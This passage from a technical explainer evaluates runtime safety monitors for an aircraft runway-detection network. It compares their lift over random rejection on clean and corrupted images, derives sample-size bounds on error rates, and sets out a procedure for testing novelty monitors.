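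The novelty monitor checks four statistics of each image: the average brightness, the average colour saturation, the entropy of the grey levels (a stand-in for contrast) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. Its designers adapted the method from *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). For each statistic, the designers fitted a smooth curve to the training values and cut off the extremes to set an accepted range. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four values falls outside its range. It uses no labels and nothing from inside the network.

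Torens and colleagues had tested whether the four statistics reveal a changed condition by sticking three layers of transparent tape over a drone's lens to imitate a blurred camera. The highest edge value in images taken with the tape was 0.01 and the lowest without it was 0.1, so the blur was easy to recognise. The trial did not test whether the statistics pick out the images on which a detector fails.

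The second monitor is a version of Outside-the-Box, the box-based monitor described earlier, applied to the runway network's features. Dario and colleagues took the feature values from just before the network's output and kept only those from correct detections, so they used labels to build this monitor. The third monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the design range, without using the image.

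### Lift on ordinary images

The study reports three measures, which Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simplified form used for runways, Safety Gain (SG) is the share of all images that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual Hazard (RH) is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and Availability Cost (AC) is the share that the detector gets right and the monitor rejects. The study does not report lift over random rejection, but the three measures determine it. The monitor rejects a share SG + AC of the images and catches a share SG/(SG + RH) of the errors, so

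lift = SG / ((SG + RH) × (SG + AC))

The percentages and lifts below are calculated in this way from the study's rounded figures.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Lift | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Novelty, from four image statistics | 19.1% | 20.3% | 1.06 | 19.9% |
| Network features | 10.6% | 19.8% | 1.87 | 18.1% |
| Position and angles | 20.5% | 22.8% | 1.11 | 19.6% |
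| All three | 40.8% | 48.0% | 1.18 | 17.7% |

The novelty monitor did about as well as chance. It caught about 91 of the 447 errors, whereas rejecting the same number of images at random would catch 85 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The feature monitor caught about 88 errors with little more than half as many rejections. Rejecting that many images at random would catch about 47.

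The novelty monitor also rejected more ordinary images than expected from its design. With the study's example cut-off of 1% applied at each end of four exactly fitted curves, the monitor would reject at most 8% of images from the training distribution. Its actual rate of 19.1% suggests that the test runways differ from the training runways in these statistics, or that the curves fit poorly. If the runways do differ, the difference had little to do with which images the detector failed on.

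Combining monitors that reject images at random would give nearly the sum of their separate gains. Dario and colleagues report this pattern for their monitors and take it as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but the pattern alone doesn't show that. Two independent monitors that rejected 20.5% and 19.1% of images at random would together reject 35.7% of the images and catch the same share of the errors. The position monitor and the novelty monitor together rejected 34.9% of the images and caught 36.6% of the errors.

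Combining all three monitors cut the Residual Hazard roughly in half, from 0.202 to 0.105, but this result calls for similar caution. Rejecting the same share of images, 40.8%, at random would have cut it to 0.120. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the three monitors accepted, so a pilot who relied on an accepted image would be only slightly safer than before.

Checking position and angles can do much better than this. In Torens and colleagues' flight tests, a network looked for people on a landing site, and some flights went far outside the design range for height, speed or camera angle. The network found 51% of the people in 587 labelled images from all the flights, but 87% of the people in the images taken within the design range. Without labels, it would have been impossible to tell that leaving the design range mattered so much more for that network than for the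 runway detector.

### Lift on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The position monitor cannot detect such changes, so they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows seven of the 15 results.

| Alteration | Detector's error rate | Rejected by novelty monitor | Errors it caught | Its lift | Lift of feature monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
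| Mild fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 36.8% | 0.92 | 1.64 |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 1.01 | 1.61 |
| Mild defocus blur | 24.6% | 34.0% | 29.7% | 0.87 | 1.63 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 15.5% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Mild brightening | 28.1% | 81.0% | 84.7% | 1.05 | 1.56 |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Severe Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.44 |

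Under the mildest Gaussian noise, the novelty monitor rejected all but about four of the 2,212 images, although the detector was right on 68% of them. The monitor caught every error, but rejecting every image would have done the same. The study correctly describes the monitor as effective at rejecting corrupted images, but the monitor's highest lift under any of the 15 alterations was 1.05.

However, a monitor that rejects a share r of the images cannot have a lift above 1/r, so the highest possible lift under mild brightening was 1.23. The results for mild fog and mild frosted blur are more informative because the monitor accepted most of those images, which made a higher lift possible. In mild fog, the detector was wrong on 22% of the images that the monitor rejected and on 26% of those it accepted. Under mild frosted blur, the lift was 0.98.

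The feature monitor did better in fog but failed in noise. Under severe noise, the detector was wrong on more than 80% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of the errors. One likely reason is that the monitor checks features only for the boxes the network draws. If noise hides the runway completely, the network draws no box, and the monitor has nothing to check.

### Recognising a condition and finding the errors within it

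A monitor with no lift inside any condition can still be useful if it distinguishes bad conditions from good ones. Suppose half of the images are ordinary and half have severe noise. The novelty monitor rejects 60% of the images and catches 84% of the errors, a lift of 1.41. Nearly all of this lift comes from detecting the noise, since the lift is 1.06 within the ordinary images and 1.00 within the noisy ones. The error rate among accepted images is 19.9%, compared with 50.9% without a monitor. The feature monitor has a lift of 0.72 on the same mixture.

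If the other half of the images has mild fog instead, the novelty monitor's lift is 0.99. The monitor still rejects foggy images about twice as often as clear ones, but the detector is wrong nearly as often on clear images as on foggy ones, so recognising fog does not help the monitor catch errors. The value of recognising a condition depends on how much worse the detector performs under it, and the four statistics contain no information about that.

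Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for corrupted images because they are rare in practice. This is reasonable for those images, since if 1% of images had mild noise, rejecting them all would waste less than 0.7% of the detector's output. The monitor wastes more on ordinary days, when it rejects 15% of all images even though the detector got them right. The researchers conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

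These results come from one detector, one set of synthetic images and one threshold for each monitor. The study used a simple novelty monitor to illustrate a principle. A richer score might do better, such as the Mahalanobis distance that Torens and colleagues also proposed for combining the statistics. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Each test image contains one runway and the detector found 78.1% of them, so it should have been wrong on at least 21.9% of the images, not the reported 20.2%. Perhaps the researchers computed the two figures at different confidence thresholds.

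The 2,212 images are also less informative than their number suggests, because there are about 28 of each runway. If the detector tends to fail on some runways and succeed on others, the feature monitor's advantage could depend on a few runways. Guerin and colleagues warned that their measures describe a monitor only for one model and one operating domain. A newer version of the data set, *LARD 2.0* (2026), draws images from five sources and would allow a more varied test. The landing system in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) rejects outputs using predicted uncertainty and consistency checks instead of novelty.

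### What a labelled sample can guarantee

Lift compares a monitor with chance, but engineers often need a limit on the error rate among the inputs it accepts. Labelled data can supply one without any assumption about smoothness or about the hypothesis class. Suppose the network is wrong on a share p of accepted inputs. The chance that n independently drawn accepted inputs contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound

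p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To show that at most 1% of accepted images are wrong, the cart's engineers therefore need about 300 accepted images without an error (exactly 299). One error raises the requirement to 473 images, and two raise it to 628. Showing a limit of one in a million requires about three million accepted images without an error.

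Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* relates the resulting limit to the patient population studied.

The calculation works for any monitor whose threshold was fixed before anyone looked at the labels. As *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) explains, each new input independently falls into one of three groups: rejected, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. Given the number of accepted inputs, the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

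Engineers who try many thresholds and keep the best one need more data, because a threshold may look good by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% chance of failure among all the rules tried. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, did this for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules, describes a binary search that examines only about ten thresholds when there are 1,000 labelled examples.

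| Rules tried | Accepted inputs without error needed for a 5% limit | For a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 299 |
| 10 | 104 | 528 |
| 315 | 171 | 871 |

The bound is valid however bad the score is, even for a monitor that rejects at random, but a monitor with a worse score has to reject more inputs to meet the error limit. Gogulapati tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was wrong on 7.1% of test images, with a limit of 5% errors among accepted images. With 1,000 labelled images, a threshold on the top-class probability met the limit while accepting 84.8% of test images, and a threshold on distance in feature space accepted 62.0%. With 250 labelled images, the probability threshold accepted 70.8%, and the distance monitor accepted none because no distance threshold could meet the limit. The experiment used one training run and a simple distance, but the ranking agrees with the larger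 comparisons described earlier.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the engineers sampled. If all 300 images show summer, and a tenth of the accepted images in service show snow, the error rate among accepted images could be as high as 10.9%. Sampling from the actual mixture would make the bound valid for the average error rate but reveal little about snow. About 30 of the 300 images would show snow, and even with no errors among them, the upper limit on the error rate for snow would be about 10%.

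The images must also be independent, and consecutive camera frames are not. For the runway detector, it is safest to count runways rather than images. Even if the detector had made no errors on the 79 test runways, the 95% upper bound on the share of new runways where it would make an error in such a test would be 3.7%.

### A procedure for judging a novelty monitor

The following steps put the cheapest checks first, so that an engineer can stop as soon as one of them fails.

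1. State the guarantee sought and where it should hold. "At most 1% of accepted images are wrong, on clear-weather approaches to new runways" is specific enough to test.
2. Count the errors on familiar inputs. Even a perfect novelty detector would leave these in place. The runway detector was wrong on about a fifth of ordinary images, so a 1% target calls for a better detector or another kind of monitor.
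3. Name the assumption that connects novelty with error on unfamiliar inputs. It might be a limit on how fast the right answer can change with distance, or a limit on the density ratio together with an unchanged relation between input and label.
4. Try to refute that assumption. Look for similar inputs with very different labels and for regions that are far more common in service than in training. Then label some inputs from the conditions most likely to break it, such as the first day of snow.
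5. Compare the monitor with random rejection at the same rate, using labelled inputs that played no part in setting the threshold. Do this separately for each condition as well as for the expected mixture, and count runways or journeys instead of frames when judging whether the difference could be luck.
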